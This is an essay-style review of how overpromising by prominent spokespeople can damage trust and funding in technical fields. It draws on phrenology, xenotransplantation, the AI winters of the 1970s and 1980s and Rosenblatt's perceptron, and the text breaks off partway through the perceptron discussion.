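# How backlash against prominent spokespeople has damaged the credibility of technical fields

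## Spokespeople and the credibility of a field

A spokesperson for a technical field is someone outsiders take to speak for it, whether or not its researchers chose them, such as a founder, a company head or someone who has written a popular book. Spokespeople can bring a field money and students it would otherwise lack. They can also overreach by making public claims or predictions that go beyond the field's evidence. When those claims fail, researchers doing adjacent work, which shares a name, method or aim with the claims, may lose trust, citations, funding or recruits even though they never made the claims themselves. Such a loss is called a spillover. Scholars disagree about how often spillovers happen and whether the spokesperson is really the one who causes the damage.

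### Why a few people stand for a field

Most people who have to form an opinion of a technical field cannot check its work. Legislators and journalists cannot rerun a fusion experiment, and physicists from other specialties usually cannot either. These people judge the field by the few people they have heard of.

Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for research funding, commissioned a Zogby Analytics poll of 1,007 American adults in early January. Only a quarter could name a living scientist, down from a third the year before, according to Albany CEO's *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science* (2026). But 88% trusted scientists as a source of medical and health information, so at least 63% trusted scientists and could not name one. The names people know can change quickly. Mentions of Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist and television presenter,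 rose by 13 points in a year, according to Research!America's *Can you name a living scientist?* (2026). Americans encounter science mainly through news reports and the scientists in film and television, according to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, so reporters and producers strongly influence which scientists the public knows.

Reporters tend to return to the sources they already have. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often major news outlets had mentioned each of the 150 most cited artificial intelligence academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, up to September 2019. Ten people accounted for 77% of the mentions in the British sample, and ten accounted for 70% in the American one. Those same people had less than a tenth of the academic citations. More than half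 of the researchers in each sample had no mentions, and the analysis found no statistically significant link between a scholar's citations and their news coverage. Ties to industry mattered far more. The 16% of scholars with a company affiliation received about 65% of the mentions, though this may be partly because companies hire people who are already well known.

Journalists the team interviewed gave practical reasons for returning to the same sources. Finding a new source takes time and may not produce a usable quotation. One reporter admitted to sticking for too long with anyone who has "a plausible manner and speaks well". Others reused quotations from published articles, so one appearance led to several more. None of these habits favors scientists who are well regarded by their peers, and once a scientist is famous, reporters start asking about matters well outside that person's expertise.

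More recent work on American coverage of AI gives a similar picture of who gets heard. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* criticised the *New York Times* for centring its coverage on commercial figures such as Elon Musk. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American dailies mostly wrote about AI with caution, but that their articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools.

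### Four audiences

A field depends on at least four audiences. Scientists in the same and neighbouring disciplines decide whom to hire, what to publish and whose work to cite. Funders decide who can afford to do the research. Legislators set public budgets and write the rules. The wider public votes, invests, donates and supplies the next students. These groups judge a field by different standards, so it can lose the trust of one while keeping that of another.

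Phrenology, the doctrine that the bumps of the skull reveal a person's character, kept much of its public following after it lost the support of other scientists. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) describes how this happened in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. George Combe, its most vocal advocate there, was popularly regarded as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820, and he urged his audiences to test phrenology by their own observations. The city's anatomists thought it worthless. Combe failed to win the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science had no phrenological section because Combe could not get permission to form one. He still lobbied successfully for rehabilitation programmes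 in prisons, arguing that phrenologists could determine scientifically what work a prisoner was fit for by feeling the prisoner's head.

Gieryn calls what the anatomists did boundary-work, meaning scientists' efforts to mark some people or claims as outside science. Scientists credit science with certain qualities, in its methods, values or practitioners, and then point out that a rival lacks them. The qualities they choose vary with the rival. John Tyndall, who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, described science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since science has all of these qualities.

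Gieryn expects boundary-work in three situations. Scientists may want to extend their authority into territory that another profession claims, as Tyndall did. They may want to shut out rivals who also call themselves scientists, as in Edinburgh. Or they may want to protect their independence by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. His example of the third is a 1982 report in which a US National Academy of Sciences panel argued that Soviet gains from American technology came mostly from espionage and equipment purchases, and hardly at all from open university research.

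The anatomists may also have excluded Combe partly out of fear for themselves. Phrenologists taught that a person's religiosity depended on the size of an organ of "veneration" in the brain, and Gieryn suggests that such claims could have provoked a religious backlash against other scientists. The exclusion may still have been justified. When the philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women, he found the opposite. Combe replied that Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Scientists later took some ideas of phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, into physiological psychology without ever accepting Combe as a scientist, so part of a discredited doctrine can survive the exclusion of its advocates.

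Average American trust in scientists has stayed high for half a century, but Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, show that a partisan gap has opened. Fifty years ago, Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did. Pew Research Center figures published in January 2026 show that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. A spokesperson whom one party admires and the other detests could therefore damage a field's credibility with half the country without changing the national average.

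People can also sometimes distinguish a field from the person at its head. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (February 2026) reported that the 1,650 adults surveyed had significantly more confidence in career scientists at federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. That distinction is easy to draw because the leaders are political appointees. It may be harder when the best-known person in a field is also a practising researcher or the field's founder.

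### Why young fields promise so much

Some overreach comes from temperament, but researchers in a new field also have strong reasons to promise a great deal. The sociology of expectations, a branch of science studies, examines those reasons. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, begin with people whose work needs continued funding but has not yet been shown to be useful. They can offer a picture of the future, which already attracts money, coordinates the work of people in different organisations and gives them a reason to carry on. The approach later became established enough for a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006).

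Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. The idea had fallen into almost complete disrepute when new methods of gene transfer revived it around 1990. Researchers hoped to give pig organs some of the genetic markers of the human immune system so that patients' bodies would not reject them, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Researchers then found further immune barriers beyond the one everybody had been working on. By the time of the interviews, people who had once shared the optimism found it hard to explain.

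Brown and Michael use the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough" to show who believes such promises. The trough is a dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory. Uncertainty is high among the people who do the work, because they see what can go wrong, and among distant critics and competitors, who object on moral, economic or political grounds. It is lowest between these groups, among people who use the knowledge without producing it. The same scientist can occupy two positions on the graph, doubtful at the bench and confident in front of investors. A spokesperson usually speaks from the second position, to listeners who already have little doubt.

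When a promise fails, the people harmed are often not the ones who benefited from it. An entrepreneur can profit from a rising share price and move on to the next new subject before the promise is due, leaving investors, patients and policymakers to bear the failure. Brown and Michael see few restraints on exaggeration in such a market. A biotechnology researcher at Edinburgh's Roslin Institute, which had started much of the excitement about cloning, told them that "the pressure is to hype" and predicted that stem cell research would meet the same obstacles as xenotransplantation. Yet a field whose members all refused to promise anything might get no money, so it is hard to say how much promising is too much.

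### What counts as damage

The claim that a spokesperson damaged a field is testable only if something measurable fell. The obvious measure is funding, best expressed as a share of spending on comparable research, since whole budgets rise and fall together. Another is the number of new researchers entering the field. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* suggests judging the health of AI in past decades by the numbers of students on AI courses, researchers and publications, and by conference attendance. It also gives evidence that funding alone can mislead. In the 1970s the most prominent American laboratories may have lost some of their military funding, but the membership of a leading society for AI researchers nearly tripled over five years of that decade.

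Publication counts respond slowly, because papers keep appearing after the grants that funded them have ended. Citations better reflect what peers think. If other scientists stop citing careful related work soon after somebody else's claim collapses, one plausible explanation is that the collapse also damaged the credibility of that work.

Surveys measure trust directly, though few ask about individual fields. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed national samples of American adults about AI scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents in 2025 rated AI scientists at 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.56 for scientists in general. They doubted AI scientists' competence less, rating it at 3.65, against 3.91 for scientists in general. The survey did not link these ratings to any spokesperson. Low trust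 also does not translate directly into lost funding. Respondents' political ideology and perceptions of the scientists together accounted for about 46% of the variation in support for federal funding of science in general, but only about 20% for AI research.

### The missing comparison

Even a clear fall in one of these measures doesn't show that a spokesperson caused it, because nobody can observe how the field would have fared without that person. Muehlhauser (2017) met this difficulty in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which examines how philanthropists can build new research fields. Two of his cases had grown very little: cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology. In both, advocates had courted a popular audience before doing much technical work and had spoken dismissively of neighbouring sciences,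 whose members then worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether this hostility made any difference, and he notes that doubts about whether the technologies are feasible might entirely explain the slow growth.

Brown and Michael's interviewees gave different explanations for the disappointment over xenotransplantation. A kidney surgeon partly blamed "a prominent scientist" who had raised expectations to an unrealistic level. A second researcher pointed to the drug companies, which saw a huge market for medicines that suppress the immune system. A third said there were more immune barriers than people had thought. All three may be right, and the interviews don't show how much each factor contributed.

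General trends can mislead in the same way. The share of Americans with confidence in scientists to act in the public interest fell from 87% in 2020 to 73% in 2023. This decline is part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions, as *The surprising truth about trust in science* points out, so it cannot simply be blamed on a famous scientist of the pandemic. Estimating a spokesperson's effect requires subtracting the decline that would have happened anyway. Researchers can sometimes estimate that decline from a similar field without a prominent spokesperson, or from the same field in another country.

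The missing comparison can also hide a benefit. If a spokesperson's promises brought in the money that later vanished, then without those promises the field might have avoided the collapse, but it might also have had no boom and ended up with fewer trained researchers.

### Three views of the damage

On the overpromising view, spokespeople damage a field by promising more than it can deliver. Funders and students arrive because of the promises and leave when the promises fail, which hurts careful researchers as well as careless ones. The best example for this view is the AI winter that began in the late 1980s, when artificial intelligence lost money and interest after a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists.

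Defenders of the results-and-money view think that technical results, budgets and institutions determine a field's fate, and that spokespeople matter little and mostly get the credit or blame afterwards. Their strongest example is AI in the 1970s, when some large funders pulled back but the research community kept growing.

According to the stigma view, other scientists are responsible because they refuse to be associated with a discredited subject. Able people then stay away whatever the evidence, and the subject cannot recover even if part of it was sound. The leading case for this view is cold fusion, the claim by two chemists in Utah in 1989 to have produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop apparatus. Gieryn devoted a chapter of his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science* to it.

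Nanotechnology is harder to match to any one view. Its first famous advocate, Eric Drexler, proposed molecular manufacturing, in which nanoscale machines would build products by guiding molecules into place. The chemist Richard Smalley publicly disputed that this could work. The most recent case is AI risk research, which studies how advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and how to prevent it. Public warnings in this field met a backlash in 2026.

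## The view that overpromising does the damage, and the AI winter of the late 1980s

If overpromising damages a field, then promises must have attracted funding, their failure must have driven funding away, and some of the people who lost funding must have promised nothing. American artificial intelligence in the 1980s comes close to meeting all three conditions and is unusually well documented. Researchers publicly discussed the danger in 1984, several years before the funding cuts, and two historians later saw many of the main funder's records.

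### What an expert system was

Much of the excitement concerned expert systems, each of which covered one narrow subject. An expert system has a knowledge base of facts and rules, often in the form "if X, then conclude Y", and an inference engine that applies the rules to reach an answer. A hypothetical system for assembling computers might contain the rule that an order with more disk drives than one cabinet can hold needs a second cabinet. "Knowledge engineers" got the rules by interviewing experts and then ran them on test cases. They traced each mistake back through the chain of rules that had produced it and went back to ask the expert what was wrong.

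Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, became the method's best-known advocate. His group's first system, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and a later one, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections. The group then removed MYCIN's medical rules to make an empty "shell" that could hold rules from another subject. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal the decisions of a highly capable professional. Collecting even that many was slow, and MYCIN's 475 rules took twenty person-years, according to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's 2002 history of the American military's largest AI programme of the period.

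The standard proof that expert systems were worth the money was XCON, also known as R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University delivered to the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1980. XCON, whose first version had 480 rules, turned each customer's requirements into a configuration that the factory could build. DEC put its savings from XCON and a companion program at over $40 million annually, and Haigh writes that almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems told how XCON had cut months from delivery times. New companies formed to sell software tools, services and specialised computers. One founder remembered that a new company seemed to appear every week, and Feigenbaum co-founded three.

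### Japan and a billion dollars

Public money followed, mainly because the Japanese government had announced the Fifth Generation project, which included work on computers that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum led a very successful campaign to present the project as an economic threat. He warned that only massive public investment in expert systems would stop Japan from overtaking the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Britain and the European Community started their own computing programmes.

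The American response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. Between 1983 and 1993 it spent an extra $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. Roland and Shiman show how the promises got into the plan. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted money for general research on chips, computer designs and AI software, but would not say exactly what it would produce or when. He liked to compare the work to the Lewis and Clark expedition, which would have been unnecessary if the explorers had known what they would find. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also believed in the research, but after sounding out Congress he had concluded that getting $600 million or more in new money would require promising specific military products by set dates.

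Cooper largely got his way. DARPA committed to producing a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. The new expert systems were to run 30,000 rules at 12,000 rules a second, while existing ones ran about 2,000 rules at 50 to 100 a second. DARPA also wanted a general-purpose tool that programmers could fill with knowledge of almost any subject, and it hired Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two young companies with close ties to Feigenbaum, to build it.

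Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, had an even larger ambition. Expert systems covered nothing outside their specialities, so in his Cyc project he set out to write down everyday knowledge, starting with an encyclopedia's worth. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system would be able to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

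### The 1984 warning

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript of a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 conference in Austin, Texas, which had begun to resemble a trade show. Drew McDermott of Yale, not the McDermott who designed XCON, opened the panel by describing a worst case. Within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles "fail to roll". The Fifth Generation would go nowhere, and the Japanese government would leave computing. Every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this an "AI winter". He thought both this and a milder version were unlikely, but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

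The panellists disagreed about how such a collapse would happen. Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried about big companies and thought that neither the press nor public opinion mattered. Firms such as Schlumberger, Xerox and Exxon had set up AI groups, but there were too few trained people to fill them, and many of the recruits had only read a book on the subject. When these groups disappointed, he predicted, company presidents would complain about AI to top Defense Department officials, and university researchers would suffer for the failures of people they had never trained. Schank also admitted that a colleague had been right to tell him, ten years earlier, that he was promising too much.

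John McDermott doubted that disappointment would cut off funding. People might have false expectations about what AI systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed or how often a finished system would make mistakes. He expected them to correct those expectations and carry on, because a useful program that fell short of their hopes was still useful. The customers he met were often more cautious than he was. A member of the audience objected that much of the large investment was going to companies that trained their staff with a book and a tutorial, and that those companies did have high expectations. Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, expected many failures but also enough successes for government funding to continue.

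One exchange showed how much of the field's reputation depended on a single program. An audience member asked for examples of successful expert systems other than R1, which he said was fast becoming ancient history. John McDermott could name several, but he did not know how widely people used the ones outside DEC or how much money they saved.

### What came of the scenario

In November 1987 Martin Marietta demonstrated the autonomous vehicle at an average of 14 kilometres an hour, four more than DARPA required, and it steered around plastic rubbish bins in the road. When a review panel met at the test site the next day, Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised the company's efforts but complained that the project was "too much demo-driven". DARPA soon dropped the remaining milestones, and it cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on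 the first phase. The army, its intended user, had shown little interest, and one officer objected that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white.

A missed deadline therefore cannot explain the cancellation, but the promises did harm the project in another way. Each demonstration had a fixed date and a large audience, so Martin Marietta's engineers avoided risky new methods from the universities and combined existing techniques that would work on the day. Roland and Shiman conclude that a project meant to put new research into use ended up stifling it.

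Other parts of the scenario came true to different degrees. The Fifth Generation did not carry Japan past the United States, whose lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. Most of the start-ups founded alongside Teknowledge and IntelliCorp disappeared. Those two survived by returning to consulting and custom work, and neither delivered the general-purpose tool. Cyc went to a private company in 1994 and has since grown to 30 million rules without fulfilling Lenat's vision. At DARPA, the mathematician Jack Schwartz took over the computing office in September 1987 and cut its combined budget for AI and robotics from $47 million that year to less than $31 million in 1989. The cut of about a third was severe but well short of Drew McDermott's worst case. Haigh's judgement in Communications of the ACM that the apocalypse arrived "just as described" fits the software market better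 than the research budget.

The field's standing fell for much longer. In Google's collection of English-language books, mentions of artificial intelligence rose steeply in the 1980s and dropped in the 1990s. By 2010 they were below a third of their peak and still falling, and mentions of expert systems had declined faster. AI researchers had dominated the first ten years of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Feigenbaum shared the 1994 award with Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon, but nobody won it for work in AI from 1995 to 2010.

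Neither measure isolates the effect of broken promises. A word can go out of fashion while the research continues, and the award often comes decades after the work, as Feigenbaum's did, so the gap may partly reflect how little the committees thought AI had achieved. Meanwhile, AI gained ground in teaching. In 1988 a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery listed AI and robotics among nine core areas of computer science, and a 1991 model curriculum included them for all students. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. If the methods had simply been exhausted, both would probably have declined there too. The figures fit better with a loss of confidence among particular funders and customers, though Korea may also have been growing from a small base.

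### Who lost without having promised

Some of those who lost funding had made the promises. DARPA's spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990, after the general-purpose tool failed to appear. But Schwartz also cut the basic AI programme, which was separate from Strategic Computing. DARPA had planned to give it $30.6 million, but it received $21.8 million, $13 million less than the year before.

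Good results did not always protect a programme. Before visiting Carnegie Mellon, Schwartz asked its researchers to show what they had achieved with three years of Strategic Computing money. They prepared figures showing their progress in speech recognition, autonomous driving and language processing. He told them he saw no improvement and no new ideas. "We were going to get an 'F' regardless," one of them recalled. Schwartz still raised the budget for speech recognition later, and he raised the budget for the university's own self-driving vehicle partly because of Kanade's prestige. Roland and Shiman report that the other AI programmes fared less well. Those included natural language understanding, whose researchers had beaten the targets DARPA set in 1983.

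Most of the people who had promoted the programme were gone by then. Cooper and Kahn both left DARPA in 1985. As in the biotechnology markets that Brown and Michael studied, the promises mostly harmed people who had not made them.

Schwartz had his own technical objections to AI, which complicate this account. In a 1987 encyclopedia article he argued that the field had found no unifying principles and that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming. He might have cut funding for expert systems even if Feigenbaum had never given an interview. Congress's deficit cuts had also reached Strategic Computing before he arrived. In 1986 its programme for new computer designs received $24 million, although it was making good progress and its manager had hoped for $40 million. But in late 1987 DARPA's leadership was pressing the AI managers to list the field's main accomplishments and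 explain how anyone could tell whether it was succeeding, which suggests that the leadership's trust in the field had weakened.

### How one broken promise lowers trust in a field

Even a calm, careful funder can hold a spokesperson's failure against other researchers. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows why. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that a funder gives a field's methods a 50% chance of being sound. A spokesperson promises a working product within five years. The funder believes that sound methods would keep this promise 60% of the time, and that unsound methods would keep it 10% of the time, perhaps by luck. Five years pass and there is no product. Sound methods would have led to that failure 40% of the time and unsound ones 90% of the time, so the chance that the methods are sound is now:

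(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

The funder's confidence has fallen from 50% to about 31%, which affects everyone who uses those methods, including people who thought the promise was foolish. A second failure of the same kind, if independent of the first, would lower it to about 16%.

Now suppose that the funder knows this person overpromises. Even sound methods would keep such a promise only 15% of the time, so they would break it 85% of the time:

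(0.5 × 0.85) ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.49

The funder's confidence hardly changes, because the promise was likely to fail whether or not the methods were sound. A funder who supports any field with at least a 40% chance of being sound would stop the funding in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. For the same reason, an exaggerator who keeps a promise helps the field less. The funder's confidence would rise to about 86% in the first case but only to 60% in the second.

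For the damage to spread, the funder must also think that other researchers resemble the spokesperson. Suppose a laboratory may or may not use the methods behind the broken promise. If the funder is certain that it does, the funder's estimate of the chance that the laboratory's methods are sound falls from 50% to 31%, as before. If the funder is certain that it does not, the estimate stays at 50%. The estimate falls to about 40% if the funder thinks there is an even chance of shared methods, and to 46% if the funder thinks the chance is one in five. Spillover therefore depends on how representative the audience thinks the spokesperson is, both of what sound methods can deliver and of the people who use them.

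This helps explain the disagreement in Austin. John McDermott's customers already discounted the claims they heard, so a failure would teach them little about AI as a whole. The company presidents Schank worried about had believed the claims and could not tell a trained AI researcher from an employee who had read a book.

It also fits how DARPA moved its money. While Schwartz was cutting funding for expert systems, he began to fund neural modelling, which drew on ideas from neuroscience. Research on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples, had developed apart from the rule-based methods of mainstream AI. Its specialists tended to avoid the AI label, as Galanos points out in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, and a 1988 DARPA study treated neural networks as distinct from AI. The study's leader expected them to provide the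 next major advance in computing. Galanos takes such continuities as a reason to distrust the whole story of AI summers and winters. The calculation would also predict them if a funder saw expert systems as poor evidence about neural networks.

New evidence can reverse the loss. Robert Simpson, one of DARPA's AI managers, listed more than eighty AI systems that were in use or at the prototype stage. The list did not persuade Schwartz, but it helped persuade his superior, Craig Fields, who restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

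### Would expert systems have failed anyway?

The most serious objection to the overpromising view is that expert systems were a poor product for most of the companies that bought them. An expert system's rules need constant revision because a company's products, prices and regulations keep changing. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. DEC could probably afford them, since even at an assumed $100,000 each they would have cost about $6 million a year, far less than the $40 million in savings it reported. Few other companies had savings on that scale, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Customers who had bought the software to replace scarce experts found that they had to hire scarce AI specialists to maintain it. This gave them good reason to stop buying, regardless of what Feigenbaum had said about Japan.

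Haigh supports this explanation by comparing expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and became a commercial product at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas of disputed practicality, produced impressive prototypes, won their inventors Turing Awards and reached the market through start-ups with close links to universities. Yet relational databases became the standard way to store corporate data, and Oracle, the best-known company selling them, became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Bold promotion therefore does not ruin a technology that customers can use and maintain.

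A defender of the overpromising view can accept all of this, because the view concerns promises that fail, and the database companies largely kept theirs. The comparison is also imperfect, since Haigh describes no database campaign on the scale of Feigenbaum's. The cost of maintenance was also partly a broken promise. John McDermott admitted on the 1984 panel that AI people liked to say their systems were easier to build than ordinary programs, and often ended up saying that they were easy.

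Maintenance costs explain the collapse of the market for expert system software, and they would probably have caused it even if salesmen had made modest claims. They do not explain why DARPA's basic AI researchers, who had no corporate customers to disappoint, also lost funding. Part of that loss came from Schwartz's own doubts about the science. The rest is the best evidence for the overpromising view in this case, but nobody has measured how large it was.

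Even that loss has to be weighed against what the promises brought in. Roland and Shiman think that nobody gets $1 billion in new money from Congress without promising a lot, and they judge that DARPA probably spent it as effectively as any government research programme. DARPA estimated that by the autumn of 1988 Strategic Computing had helped to produce 120 master's degrees and 100 doctorates in computer science. If Kahn had gone to Congress with his Lewis and Clark comparison and no list of products, the programme might have received much less money and trained fewer researchers before the 1988 cuts.

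## The view that results and money decide, and AI in the 1970s

Popular histories of artificial intelligence often include an earlier AI winter, from about 1974 to 1980, after years of extravagant promises. Thomas Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that this winter never happened. AI's leading figures had made some very bad predictions, and critics had published books attacking them, but the field kept growing. Defenders of the results-and-money view would expect this, since they think famous people's forecasts make little difference.

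### The usual story

Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon was among the people best placed to speak for AI, having written a famous theorem-proving program with his colleague Allen Newell. In 1960 Simon forecast that machines would be technically able to do every job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". He expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving ability within ten years. He wrote that as machines replaced professionals, more people would work as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives elephants) and fewer as scientists or executives.

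The forecast's ten years ended in 1970, and Simon and Newell shared the Turing Award in 1975. The forecast evidently hadn't ruined Simon's standing among computer scientists, though the award was for older work and doesn't show that anyone still believed the forecast.

In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, issued a harshly critical report on progress in machine translation, and American funding for it largely ended. The panel was judging whether the technology worked, so this episode fits the results-and-money view well.

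In 1972 Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, surveyed AI for the Science Research Council, which funded British university research. His survey, which people usually blame for the AI winter, appeared the next year with replies from specialists in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). He divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C was the use of computer models to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between the two, and consisted mainly of building robots that imitated human abilities without doing any useful job.

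Lighthill saw respectable progress in automation and in brain modelling, though less than people had hoped for. But he thought automation had more in common with engineering, and brain modelling with biology, than either had with the other. The case for treating AI as a single field therefore depended on the bridge between them, where he found the results even more disappointing. In the popular version, British support collapsed, funders elsewhere started asking harder questions, and AI research came to a halt.

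### Members and grants

Haigh tested this story by looking for signs that the research community had shrunk. SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. Membership grew roughly 19% a year before the report and 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the growth of computing doesn't fully explain the rise. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to the AI group. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common through the 1970s in Google's English-language books collection. The only pause in its rise came in the mid-1960s, which most histories describe as a golden age.

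These figures rule out a general flight from AI, but they are weak evidence about funding. Joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, and some of the new members may have been onlookers. SIGART's bulletin later described part of the American AI community as a diffuse set of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. SIGART was also American, so its growth is very weak evidence about AI in Britain.

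Haigh accepts that the best-known American laboratories may have suffered. DARPA (ARPA until the early 1970s) had given large contracts to a few places, mainly MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or promised products. By one estimate, it supplied about 75% of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974. A cut at DARPA could remove much of the field's money without affecting most of the people in it. Those who lost grants were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, and Haigh suspects that their experience came to be told as the history of the whole field. But he gives no figures for total AI spending in the 1970s, so total funding may still have fallen.

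If funding did fall, broken promises may not have been the reason. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military use, because legislators worried during the Vietnam War about the armed forces' power over universities. The Mansfield Amendment had already imposed a similar requirement on the Pentagon's 1970 budget, and the growth of federal science funding had slowed from about 1965. None of this was aimed at AI. The pressure to show military uses may even have encouraged the later promises of military products in Strategic Computing.

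### What Lighthill's report did in Britain

Haigh writes that the research council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. But Lighthill himself said the council was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted an outsider's view. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, drew on Lighthill's papers and found that the council had given him a preliminary steer. This is good evidence that the report was less independent than it looked, though a steer is not an order to close a laboratory. Agar also finds that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he might have disliked the robots without any prompting.

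The council was certainly concerned about money. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, both wanted expensive American computers, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025). The council also worried that AI research wasn't delivering the results its advocates had promised, which gives the overpromising view some support here.

Michie's laboratory also had internal troubles. He had recruited two distinguished scientists from Cambridge, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins. Gregory left in 1970. The remaining staff quarrelled over administrative work and access to computers until the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department. When the council invited replies to Lighthill, Michie passionately defended the laboratory and asked for more money, while Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. The sociologist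 James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, says that Edinburgh's AI researchers had also annoyed other departments by getting too much publicity and doing too little teaching. Publicity therefore did some harm, but through resentment within the university rather than through a famous prediction that failed.

Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly, and an overview later added to Lighthill's report describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. Haigh's claim holds for the American research community but not for British funding. British AI later recovered. In 1982 Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a review that recommended strengthening Edinburgh's staff and facilities. By then the British government was preparing its response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

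### Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron

Neural networks are a harder test of the results-and-money view because they had a celebrated spokesperson, a proven technical weakness and powerful rivals. The fullest account is Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved.

In July 1958, Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory and the project's sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, held a press event in Washington to present the perceptron, a machine designed to learn from examples. Nobody had built one yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer. The program correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right of a field in 97 of 100 cases. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence".

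The demonstration was much more modest than the headlines suggested. The perceptron sorted images by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors, so it could tell left from right, but it could not have told a square from a triangle of similar size if each appeared randomly on either side. Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", though he himself had told reporters that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's grant, welcomed the coverage because a government agency needs public support.

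A basic perceptron unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. After a wrong answer, a rule adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights would do a task, the rule would find one after a finite number of corrections, but for many tasks no such set exists.

The simplest example is a unit that should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose its weights are *a* and *b* and its threshold is *t*. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so *t* cannot be less than zero. It must fire for either input alone, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least as large as *t*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

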